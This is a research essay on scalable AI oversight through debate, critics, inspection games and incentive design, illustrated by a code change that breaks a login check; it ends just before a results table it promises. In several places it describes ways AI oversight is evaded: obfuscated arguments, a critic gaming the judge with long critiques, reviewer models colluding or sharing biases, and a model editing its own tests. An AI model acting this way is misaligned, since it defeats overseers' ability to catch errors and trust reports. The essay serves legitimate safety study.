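# Adversarial checks and explicit safeguards in AI oversight: when opposing incentives are enough

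## What an adversarial check is and what it asks of the parties

In an adversarial check, one party gains by exposing another's errors, so the overseer does not have to find them alone. Law courts and financial markets both rely on such checks. AI researchers have adopted the idea for scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer (a person or a smaller model) can supervise a more capable AI system. Such an overseer cannot check the system's work by redoing it, but may still be able to follow another party's explanation of a mistake.

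Suppose a coding model submits a one-line change to the software behind a company's login page, and a reviewer who programs less well than the model must accept or reject it. The line looks routine but breaks the password check. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces a product in which teams of AI agents review code, describes a similar real incident. A one-line change to a live service would have broken its authentication, but the agents flagged it before anyone merged it. The engineer said they would not have caught it alone. Adversarial checks depend on faults being like this one, which was "easy to read past in the diff but obvious once pointed out".

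### Ways of giving someone a reason to object

Debate is the best-known design. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, either a human or a model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The verdict sets the reward, and one side's win is the other's loss. On the login change, one model would argue that the line is safe, and its opponent would win by showing the reviewer how a stranger could now get in. The design depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, though proofs exist for idealised versions of the game.

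"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the debate had ended before that last reply, the judge might have chosen wrongly. The debaters did not have to list every fact about either place, because each had a reason to raise the fact that hurt the other's case.

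A critic is a model asked or trained to find faults in another model's output. The roles are unequal, since one model does the work and the other only objects. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single Google model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. They polled the judge eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The natural comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer without a critic.

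Red-versus-blue testing comes from computer security. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, and a blue team as the group that defends against it. A red team would test the login change by trying to log in without a password, rather than arguing about it. Even a weak reviewer can recognise a successful login as an objection. But the red team objects because it is assigned to, and whether its members gain by finding more depends on how the organisation pays and promotes them.

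An explicit safeguard, also called an anti-gaming defence, is a rule, limit, audit or penalty that the overseer adds specifically to stop gaming. The company could cap the length of the arguments models give the reviewer, or have a senior engineer retest one in twenty changes, chosen at random. It could also dock the coding model's reward for each fault that surfaces later, or monitor the model's reasoning and actions. All of these burden the overseer whether or not anything is wrong, and most require the overseer to guess in advance how models will cheat, whereas an objector with a stake in the outcome can respond to cheating that nobody foresaw.

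### The claim and the links it depends on

The claim examined here is that opposed incentives can make explicit safeguards unnecessary. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) makes a version of this claim, proposing that models trade on the answer to a question until the price settles. According to the paper, turning the search for truth into "an equilibrium of incentives" could offer a robust and scalable alternative to debate and oversight.

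In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an adversarial check worked but needed an explicit safeguard. Training with a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer than training without one. But in early runs the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The team had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer and deduct reward for any excess. They think debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them, though they concede that the cap also stops the critic from making some points clearly.

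With an adversarial check, the reviewer learns that the login change is broken only if five conditions hold. An objector must look at the change, find the fault, and stand to gain by reporting it. The judge must understand the report, and nobody can have made the objector a better offer to stay silent. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59% of the time.

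Finding the fault and getting the judge to understand it are hard to separate in practice. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score at telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. In the other two it made no difference. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's statement as something to verify. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge mostly summarised what it had heard. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent, the experiment cannot show which mattered more, and five pairings is a small sample.

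The choice of judge also matters, since a protocol that helps one judge may do nothing for another, or harm it. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance.

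False alarms do harm, so a reviewer doesn't always gain by reporting a possible problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rule behind OpenAI's code reviewer. A finding is worth raising when the chance that it is correct, times the loss it would prevent, exceeds the human effort of verifying it plus the chance that it is wrong times the loss from a false alarm. Suppose the reviewer model is 40% sure that the login change is broken, a true finding prevents a loss of 10 units, verification takes 2 and a false alarm causes a loss of 5. The expected value is 4 − 2 − 3, or −1, so the model should not report it. OpenAI's team deliberately accepted some missed bugs because engineers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

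The last link, the better offer, covers side payments and also tacit understandings in which two models learn to go easy on each other.

Even an unbroken chain protects only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many sets of true arguments can win the same debate, and that a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. In their model, small biases in the debater's reports don't change the outcome, but they leak information about an unrelated matter, and this information adds up over the rounds. The reviewer could make the right decision about the login change and still get a slanted picture of the rest of the codebase. If the opponent's reward depends only on the verdict, it gains nothing by correcting that picture.

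### The inspection game

Looking comes before everything else in the chain, and looking costs money. Game theorists study this link under the name of the inspection game. Let *q* be the error rate, the share of submitted changes that are bad. Let *d* be the chance that an objector who looks at a bad change finds the fault, *a* the chance that the judge credits a valid objection, *B* the reward for a credited objection, and *c* the cost of looking. A self-interested objector looks only if

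*q · d · a · B > c*

Suppose *d* = 0.6, *a* = 0.8, *B* = 50 and *c* = 3. If one change in five is bad, looking earns the objector 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 50 = 4.8 on average and costs 3, so the objector looks. If one in ten is bad, looking earns only 2.4 on average, so the objector does not look. The break-even error rate is 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5%. Below that rate, the objector loses on average by looking, so the check alone does not drive errors to zero. If the coding model makes honest mistakes in 5% of its changes, nobody has a reason to look and all of the mistakes go through.

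Better terms lower the threshold but don't remove it. Cutting the cost of a look from 3 to 1 lowers it to about 4%. With the cost still at 3, a judge who credits only three valid objections in ten raises it to a third. Anthropic says its code reviews average $15 to $25 each. At $20 a look, with the same *d* and *a*, a bounty hunter searching code in which one change in a hundred is bad would need a reward of about $4,170 per credited fault to break even.

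If the author of the change can choose to cheat, the error rate depends on the checking. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the standard version. An offender gains *g* from an undetected violation and incurs a penalty *p*, larger than *g*, if an inspector catches it. An inspector loses *k* by inspecting and earns *r* for a catch. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If inspectors always inspect, nobody offends, so inspecting becomes a waste, and once it stops, offending is worthwhile again. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, both sides randomise. Violations occur at the rate *k/r*, which makes inspectors indifferent, and inspections at the rate *g/p*, which makes offenders indifferent. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for inspections that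 miss violations, as *d* does here, and also finds that violations and inspections persist.

A harsher penalty reduces how often the objector needs to check, but it doesn't change the violation rate. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) makes this point about police and criminals, and it also applies to the login page. Suppose that slipping a bad change through is worth 10 to the coding model and that a credited objection costs it 40. The model is then indifferent between submitting a bad change and a good one when the objector looks at about 52% of changes. If the penalty doubles to 80, the objector needs to look at only 26%. The violation rate is 12.5% in both cases because it depends on the objector's own costs and rewards.

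This result depends on an idealised equilibrium. When Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations whose members copy more successful peers, heavy and very light penalties both tended to eliminate offending, and middling penalties worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty again made no difference, and if offending started below the threshold *k/r*, the whole population became offenders. This is a concern for AI oversight, where errors may be rare at first and competent checkers are few, though copying peers is a loose model of AI training.

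Blockchain designers call this difficulty the verifier's dilemma. Some of their systems accept a submitted computation unless someone challenges it. *opML* (2024) applies this scheme to machine learning. In its analysis, a rational validator never checks when the probability of cheating is lower than the cost of checking divided by what the validator has at stake. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that when verifiers can report only "right" or "wrong", no payment scheme has a pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which neither party randomises) where both the party doing the work and the party checking it are honest.

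One response is to keep errors from becoming rare. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) simulated the Ethereum network, found that the problem got worse as invalid transactions became rarer, and suggested that operators make sure some transactions are invalid. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) also considers planting mistakes, as well as hidden rewards that only a proper search would find. However, checkers may learn who plants the mistakes and check only that party's work, and someone has to bear the losses when the mistakes are discovered.

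The other response is for the overseer to promise inspections and keep the promise even when they find nothing. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to a random schedule gets lawful behaviour for as long as inspections remain. On the login page, with a penalty of 40, an overseer who commits to checking 53% of changes makes deliberate sabotage unprofitable on average, and the checking uses about 1.6 units per change. With this commitment, a higher penalty reduces the checking needed. At a penalty of 80, a rate of 27% is enough, which halves the units used. But a random audit under a binding commitment is an explicit safeguard, and it works because the overseer makes checks that no self-interested objector would make.

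During training, the program calls on the critic for every solution, so the critic does not choose whether to check one. But if the critic receives whatever reward the solver loses, and the solver is nearly always right, most of the reward available to the critic comes from persuading the judge to reject correct answers.

### Why markets are a useful comparison

Financial and prediction markets run on the same principle as AI debate and are much older. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so they can read the price as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 60 cents, a trader with good reason to think the event 90% likely can expect to earn an average of 30 cents on each contract she buys. That profit gives her a reason to buy, which pushes the price towards the truth without anyone having to appoint her to correct it.

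In a prediction market, the price corresponds to the judge's current belief, the trader to the critic, and settlement (the measurement or ruling that decides what a contract pays) to the reward rule. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) builds an oversight scheme on this mapping. One model predicts what a human will conclude about a question after hearing all the arguments, and that prediction acts as the price. An adversary then looks for the argument that would move the human furthest from the prediction. If the prediction is 70% "yes" and an argument would bring the human down to 40%, the adversary is like a trader who buys "no" at 30 cents and sees it rise to 60. The rounds continue until the prediction stops moving. Unlike an ordinary prediction market, which settles on an outside event, this scheme settles on the human's belief.

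The inspection problem also arises in markets. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz argued that if prices already reflected everything informed traders knew, nobody could earn back the cost of becoming informed. Nobody would then pay for information, so prices would have none to reflect. In their model, markets settle at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough for informed traders to recover their costs. Cheaper information makes prices more accurate, much as a lower *c* reduces the error rate at which checking stops.

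Evidence from markets needs care when applied to AI oversight. Anyone who notices a wrong price can trade on it, including people the organisers have never heard of. In most AI schemes, the overseer picks the objector. Kenton and colleagues also used the same model on both sides, so the critic may well share the solver's blind spots.

Traders also risk their own money. A trader who is often wrong loses capital and, with it, influence on the price, whereas a critic that raises bad objections loses only what the reward rule takes away. Letting anyone enter without such a stake can overwhelm the judge. This happened to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, when they paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post from the project, junk reports became so frequent that curl closed its bounty on 1 February 2026. The junk disappeared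 after the project returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March. Reports now arrive at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all written with AI help, and 15 to 16% are confirmed vulnerabilities. The post does not separate the effect of closing the bounty from that of better AI tools, which make flaws easier to look for and more likely to be found. The maintainers still have to read every report, and the post predicts that the volume will worsen their overload.

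## What the theory proves about opposed parties

The maintainers of curl have to read whatever outsiders send them. Anyone in that position would like to know when they can rely on interested parties to reveal what matters. Economists worked out part of the answer long before anyone proposed debates between AI systems.

### Evidence that parties can hide but not forge

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models a decision-maker who learns only what interested parties choose to tell her. The parties can keep quiet or be vague, but they cannot lie, because she can verify whatever they assert.

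Suppose the coding model has run four tests on the login change and can show the reviewer any number of the results. If she knows that it ran four tests and that it wants her approval, she doesn't need an opponent. When it shows her three passes, she assumes the fourth test failed, so a model with four passes will show all four. Competition matters when the reviewer is less shrewd or knows less. If she has never heard of the fourth test, she will approve the change after seeing three passes. A critic that has the same results and wants the change rejected will then show her the failure. If the two sides want opposite decisions, then whenever the evidence she has seen would lead her to the wrong one, the side that would lose can correct her.

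The party with a reason to correct the decision-maker must already have the evidence, though, and she must decide correctly once she has seen all of it. The parties' interests must also actually conflict. If the coding model and the critic both benefit when the change is approved, the critic adds nothing. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition alone is not generally enough when the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed.

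Gathering evidence usually takes effort, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. In its model, evidence can favour a change in either of two directions, and evidence on both sides cancels out. Suppose a company plans to launch a new login system in June. Evidence of demand would favour moving the launch to May, and evidence of faults would favour July. If the company receives both kinds of evidence or neither, it keeps to June. The company cannot see how hard anyone searches, and it pays them according to the decision alone.

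Suppose each search succeeds 60% of the time. A neutral investigator who looks for evidence on one side changes the date 60% of the time. If she looks on both sides, she changes it only 48% of the time, because her findings often cancel. No bonus for changing the date, however large, will get her to search the second side, and a bonus for keeping the June date would pay her even if she didn't search at all.

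If searches succeed only 30% of the time, a bonus can work but is expensive. If each search costs 3, the second raises the chance of a change from 30% to 42%, so the bonus must be at least 25, and the company pays 10.5 on average for work that costs 6. Two advocates, one for May and one for July, would do the same work for an average total of 6, because each gets his way 21% of the time and a prize of about 14.3 covers the cost of his search.

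All this depends on the company paying investigators according to the decision. If it could pay for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do just as well. Debate training normally rewards debaters according to the verdict, so the argument for having two parties applies there too, but it still assumes that neither can forge evidence.

### Debate between players without limits

In both economic models the decision-maker can take in all the evidence once someone shows it to her, but a reviewer who oversees a more capable AI system often cannot. Irving and colleagues proved that debate also overcomes this limitation in an idealised setting.

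The theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, with memory that grows only polynomially with the question's length *n* (as *n*² or *n*³ does, rather than exponentially, as 2ⁿ does). For any such question, there is a judge who needs only polynomial time and whose verdict is right if both debaters play optimally. Without debaters, such a judge can answer only the questions in P, which are easy to solve directly. With one unopposed adviser, she can also answer those in NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies them. Each further exchange of argument and counterargument is believed to let her answer more questions, and a polynomial number of exchanges is enough for all of PSPACE.

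Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Her opponent, Bob, makes her split the count. There are 15 primes up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100, so she has to overstate at least one half to reach 26. If she claims 15 and 11, Bob points to the upper half and she splits that. After at most seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and rules against her. Each extra split doubles the range a debate can cover. A thousand splits would cover every number up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the judge would still only have to add pairs of counts and check one number at the end.

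Bob, however, has to know which half is wrong. He can count the primes up to 100 himself, but counting those up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps with the best method Irving and colleagues cite, more than any computer will ever carry out. The theorem puts no limit on what the debaters can compute, so it assumes Bob can compute the answer. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies, and they don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

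### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that, because real debaters have limits, a dishonest one could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges and repaired several faults in the rules, but they had no fix for these obfuscated arguments.

Suppose, for example, that *N* is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that *N* is prime. She divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, though Alice doesn't need to know which. Bob knows she is wrong about *N* because a standard test shows within moments that it is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them at that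 size. Whichever range Bob challenges probably contains no factor, and Alice then splits it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each. His chance of picking the right range at every step is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

In this case the judge could run the test herself and ignore the debate. The problem arises when she has no such test and Bob can only tell her that there is a mistake somewhere. She can't take his word for it, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

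An obfuscated argument breaks the second link in the chain. Bob is willing to look and would profit from a valid objection, but his chance *d* of finding the fault is close to zero. In the inspection formula, such a small *d* makes looking unprofitable at any realistic reward, and a larger reward doesn't raise *d* because it doesn't help Bob factor *N*.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob then names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Because every step is written out and a person could check each one, Bob can find an error by working through them in order. An honest debater has to do little more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human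 judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

People often disagree about a step, so a second version of the protocol lets human judgement vary. In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She drops one and estimates that three in four people would agree it is flawed. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three in four.

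This version needs a further condition, because many slight misjudgements could add up to a wrong conclusion. A number *K* measures how far a small shift in people's judgements can move the final answer, and the number of human judgements grows with *K*². It is still constant in the technical sense of not depending on the length of the argument, but it is not small. With *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for roughly 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step, taking natural logarithms. (A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.)

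The main drawback is the need for a written argument. A coding model would have to document how and why every part of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Some correct conclusions may have no written justification that a person could follow even in principle, and the theorems don't cover those. After training, the human no longer takes part, and the operator trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Bob colluded with Alice, his silence could lead the operator to trust a wrong answer.

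Computer scientists have long known how a weak verifier can question a single powerful prover and catch it lying, but the main theorems fail when the computation depends on human judgements that the verifier can only ask for, one at a time. Adding a second, competing prover solves this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) identifies two cases in which one prover is enough. In the first, the conclusion would hold even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. In the second, the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern, which seems a strong assumption about people.

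### Prover-estimator debate

Making Alice write everything down gives up the best feature of the original design, which let debaters go straight to the disputed point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring it back by changing Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

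1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small payment if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one of these combinations, and a fixed rule works out what it implies for the original question. If Bob's new numbers imply a higher probability than he first gave, and Alice had called his first number too low, then on average she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If she called the wrong direction, she pays him.
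5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the two of them repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
6. In the last round a human judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins or loses the gap between the human's answer and Bob's probability, again depending on whether she called the direction correctly.

In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Every range then has a 90% chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with his view that *N* is not prime. If Alice picked a range and bet that 90% was too low, and the bet could be settled immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, for an average gain of zero. To profit, she would have to know where the factor is. Alice therefore has no profitable bet when nobody can find the flaw, whereas such a flaw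 made her the winner in the older game.

The protocol has two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her breakdown is stable, in a sense explained below, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on all but a small share of questions, whatever Bob does. Here *d* is the number of rounds (not the detection chance of the inspection formula), and ρ measures stability. Soundness means that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with comparable computing power can limit her average payoff to her accuracy times that same amount, plus a small error. If Alice answers 80% of questions correctly, this Bob can therefore limit her to about 80% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice.

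Training relies on that difference, which can be small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the reward for honesty is 1/256, and dropping to 80% accuracy lowers Alice's reward by less than a thousandth of the stake in the last round.

A breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, so ρ limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can add up. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning the conclusion would require a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all the studies) to be wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its hundred steps fails has a ρ of 100.

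Much of what overseers want to check resembles the hundred-step argument. The login change, for example, is safe only if every path through the password check is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the coding model supply overlapping tests, so that the case for its code doesn't depend on any single test. For mathematics, they suggest proofs that a computer can check. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she tends to lose even when she is right, because the protocol cannot distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one and rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. That seems right for a safety method, but it means the overseer will sometimes reject correct work.

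The soundness proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find him some other way. His size grows very fast with the number of subclaims in each round. One factor in the bound on his size is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. He is also a response to one particular Alice. The guarantee holds in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

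The main theorem in the paper's first version, from 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected it, and are now co-authors.

### Sampling instead of searching

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in them. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with odds based on how much the conclusion depends on each, and the debate continues on that one. After *d* rounds, a human judges the remaining claim.

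Suppose Alice says two-thirds of the published papers support her statistical method, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she cites must then be wrong or irrelevant, so a paper picked at random from them has at least a one in four chance of being a bad one. If she instead says 50 papers out of 99 support her, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to read all 50 to find it. Her ρ is then 50, so with a limit of 4 she would lose before the debate started.

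If Alice's original answer is wrong, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false claim, so a debate of *d* rounds catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would catch her with 95% confidence. If she splits each claim into 99 parts, the full tree has about 970,000 claims at the bottom.

The new protocol relaxes two conditions of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each individual question, rather than only on average over many. Following the rules honestly is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They kept the limit on sensitivity and proved that it has to stay as long as the judge is a black box, meaning that the judge answers questions but nobody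 can inspect the reasoning. If the claims at the bottom of the tree are all distinct, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* human judgements, or 58 in the example. This bound holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge as much as he can, so motivating him better wouldn't lower it.

Bob does not have to know which of Alice's claims are false. He solves an optimisation problem and draws a random number, and the overseer could run a program to do both. This counts against the idea that opposed incentives make explicit safeguards unnecessary. The protocol with the strongest guarantee so far limits what Alice may argue and randomly audits what she says, and it depends very little on Bob's wish to win.

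### Rewards that depend on another agent

The debate theorems assume that the debaters want to win. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies what rewards would make AI agents behave well when the designer doesn't know their goals or abilities. As in Milgrom and Roberts, the agents can hide information but not fake it, so a capable model can pretend to be weak, but a weak one can't pass a test beyond its abilities. In two of the paper's schemes, agents check each other.

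One of these is peer scoring, which pays an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report. Their example fits the login change. Suppose half of all changes are safe. Two AI reviewers look at each change, and when it is safe neither of them finds a fault. When it is unsafe, exactly one of them does. Both would like every change approved, and the human wants only the safe ones approved. A reviewer that has found a fault knows that the other has not. A reviewer that has found nothing should think it two-thirds likely that the other has found nothing either. The designer can therefore attach a prediction to each report and score it against what the other reviewer reports:

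| Own report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that has found a fault scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. A reviewer that has found nothing scores an average of 5/9 by saying so and 1/3 by inventing a fault. A further payment cancels the reviewers' preference for approvals, and an unlimited penalty deters them from acting against the decision their reports imply. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a scheme like this can bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of.

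This result depends on strong assumptions. The designer must know what each type of agent believes about the others, and no two types may have the same beliefs. If a reviewer that found a fault and one that found nothing had the same expectations of their colleague, the scores could not distinguish them. The rewards must also be free to give and unlimited in size. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), whose experiments Bergemann and colleagues discuss, require less of the designer because they use an expert model to estimate how one agent's answer predicts another's.

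Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. Suppose one reviewer always reports a fault, the other never does, and neither looks at the code. The one that always reports a fault scores 1 and would get 7/9 if it stopped. The other scores 1/9 and would get −1 if it started reporting faults too. Neither gains by switching alone, and the human ends up rejecting every code change, safe or not. The reviewers' combined score would be higher if both were honest, but the scheme doesn't ensure that they will be. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out bad equilibria to later work.

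The other scheme, coupled rewards, bases each model's reward on how far its answer is from the other's. Suppose two models each estimate how many hours of testing the login system needs. The right figure is θ, but one model is biased toward answering θ + *b*₁ and the other toward θ + *b*₂. The human knows neither θ nor the biases, but she knows that the biases are in opposite directions, and she knows the curve that gives *b*₂ as a function of *b*₁. The scheme lets a small disagreement remain, in proportion to the difference between the biases, because models rewarded only for agreeing could agree on a wrong number. She can work out both biases from the curve and the size of the disagreement, and she can set the rewards in advance to cancel them.

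On the simplest curve, the models' biases are always equal and opposite. If the biases are +2 and −2 hours, each model misses by two hours without the scheme. If the designer sets the scheme's tuning parameter to 0.1, each misses by 0.2 hours, and a smaller setting reduces the error further.

But suppose that both models are biased by +2 hours while the designer still believes in the curve. The models then give identical answers, which the scheme treats as a sign that neither is biased, so both answers stay two hours too high. Models with similar training may well share such a bias. Bergemann and colleagues say that the method no longer reaches the ideal outcome when the biases can take any combination of values, and they leave open how best to couple rewards in that case.

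In another case, a weak model sets the rewards of a stronger one. If the weak model can choose any rewards, it corrects the strong model's bias but substitutes its own. The designer can prevent this by restricting the weak model to a particular menu of rewards. With this menu, any misreport of the strong model's bias would sometimes give the strong model an incentive to take an extreme action that is very bad for the weak one. The designer only has to know an upper limit on the weak model's bias, but the weak model needs exact information about the strong model's bias, perhaps from reading its reasoning. The menu is an explicit safeguard that limits what the overseer's own helper, the weak model, may do.

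### What no incentive supplies

In all of these results the rewards do their work only after someone has put other things in place:

- Evidence has to be hard to forge. A coding model that can edit the test results, or the tests, is outside Milgrom and Roberts's model. The overseer has to keep the testing machinery out of its reach, and an opponent's wish to win doesn't do that for her.
- The judge has to be right about the small question that reaches her at the end. The debate proofs let people disagree about a step, but they treat the overall pattern of human answers as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are simply wrong about some questions. Debaters who want to win have every reason to find those questions, and whether real judges hold up against trained debaters is a matter for experiment.
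- The argument has to have the right shape. Somebody must be able to write it out in full, or break it down so that no single step carries too much weight. Rewards encourage Alice to look for such a breakdown, but they can't create one where none exists.
- Training has to arrive at the equilibrium that the proofs describe. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why it should. They worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first one that starts lying again. The inspection game has the same difficulty with rare errors.
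- The designer has to know something about the agents already, such as what each type believes about the others or how their biases are related, and has to stick to the announced rewards.
- The parties have to remain opposed. A rule that gives one side whatever the other loses makes them opponents within the game, but it has no hold over a side deal or over anything they want that the verdict doesn't touch.

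## How well critics and red teams find real faults

Researchers estimate *d*, an objector's chance of finding a fault, by giving critics and red teams work whose faults the researchers already know. The inspection formula and the debate theorems don't give a value for it.

### Early critics and invented faults

Saunders and colleagues, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and McAleese and colleagues, in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), tested critic models. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of this work, the models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics also invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise.

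In newer experiments, another model often takes the place of the human reader. Critics still invent faults, though on some tasks they now do so rarely. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested objected to 1–3% of correct answers on logic puzzles and 4–16% on programming problems. One critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that lowers a counter at the end of each pass, and so concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the program's author pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace.

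### Five pairings of critic and judge

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model writes a solution and argues for it. The same model, acting as critic, then reads the solution, agrees or disagrees, and argues for its view. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The team used 976 competitive programming problems, for which hidden tests determine whether a solution is right, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

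The baseline was open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In some earlier comparisons, researchers assigned the answer, sometimes a wrong one, which made consultancy look unfairly bad and debate look better by comparison.

Most of the solutions were right, so a judge that accepted everything would be fairly accurate but useless. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the judge's scores on the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong". The score for each verdict is twice the number of times the judge gave it correctly, divided by that same number plus all of the judge's errors. If 74 of 100 programs are right, a judge that accepts all of them scores 0.85 on "right" and 0 on "wrong", for a macro-F1 of 0.43.

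Those proportions match the pairing in which Qwen3.5-122B wrote the programs and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged them. Out of every 100 programs, the judge in consultancy accepted 16 of the 26 wrong ones and rejected three or four of the right ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.69. With a critic, it accepted about nine of the wrong ones and rejected no more of the right ones than before, and its macro-F1 rose to 0.83.

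The table gives the results for all five pairings. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, first in consultancy and then in debate. These shares come from an AI reviewer that read the transcripts.

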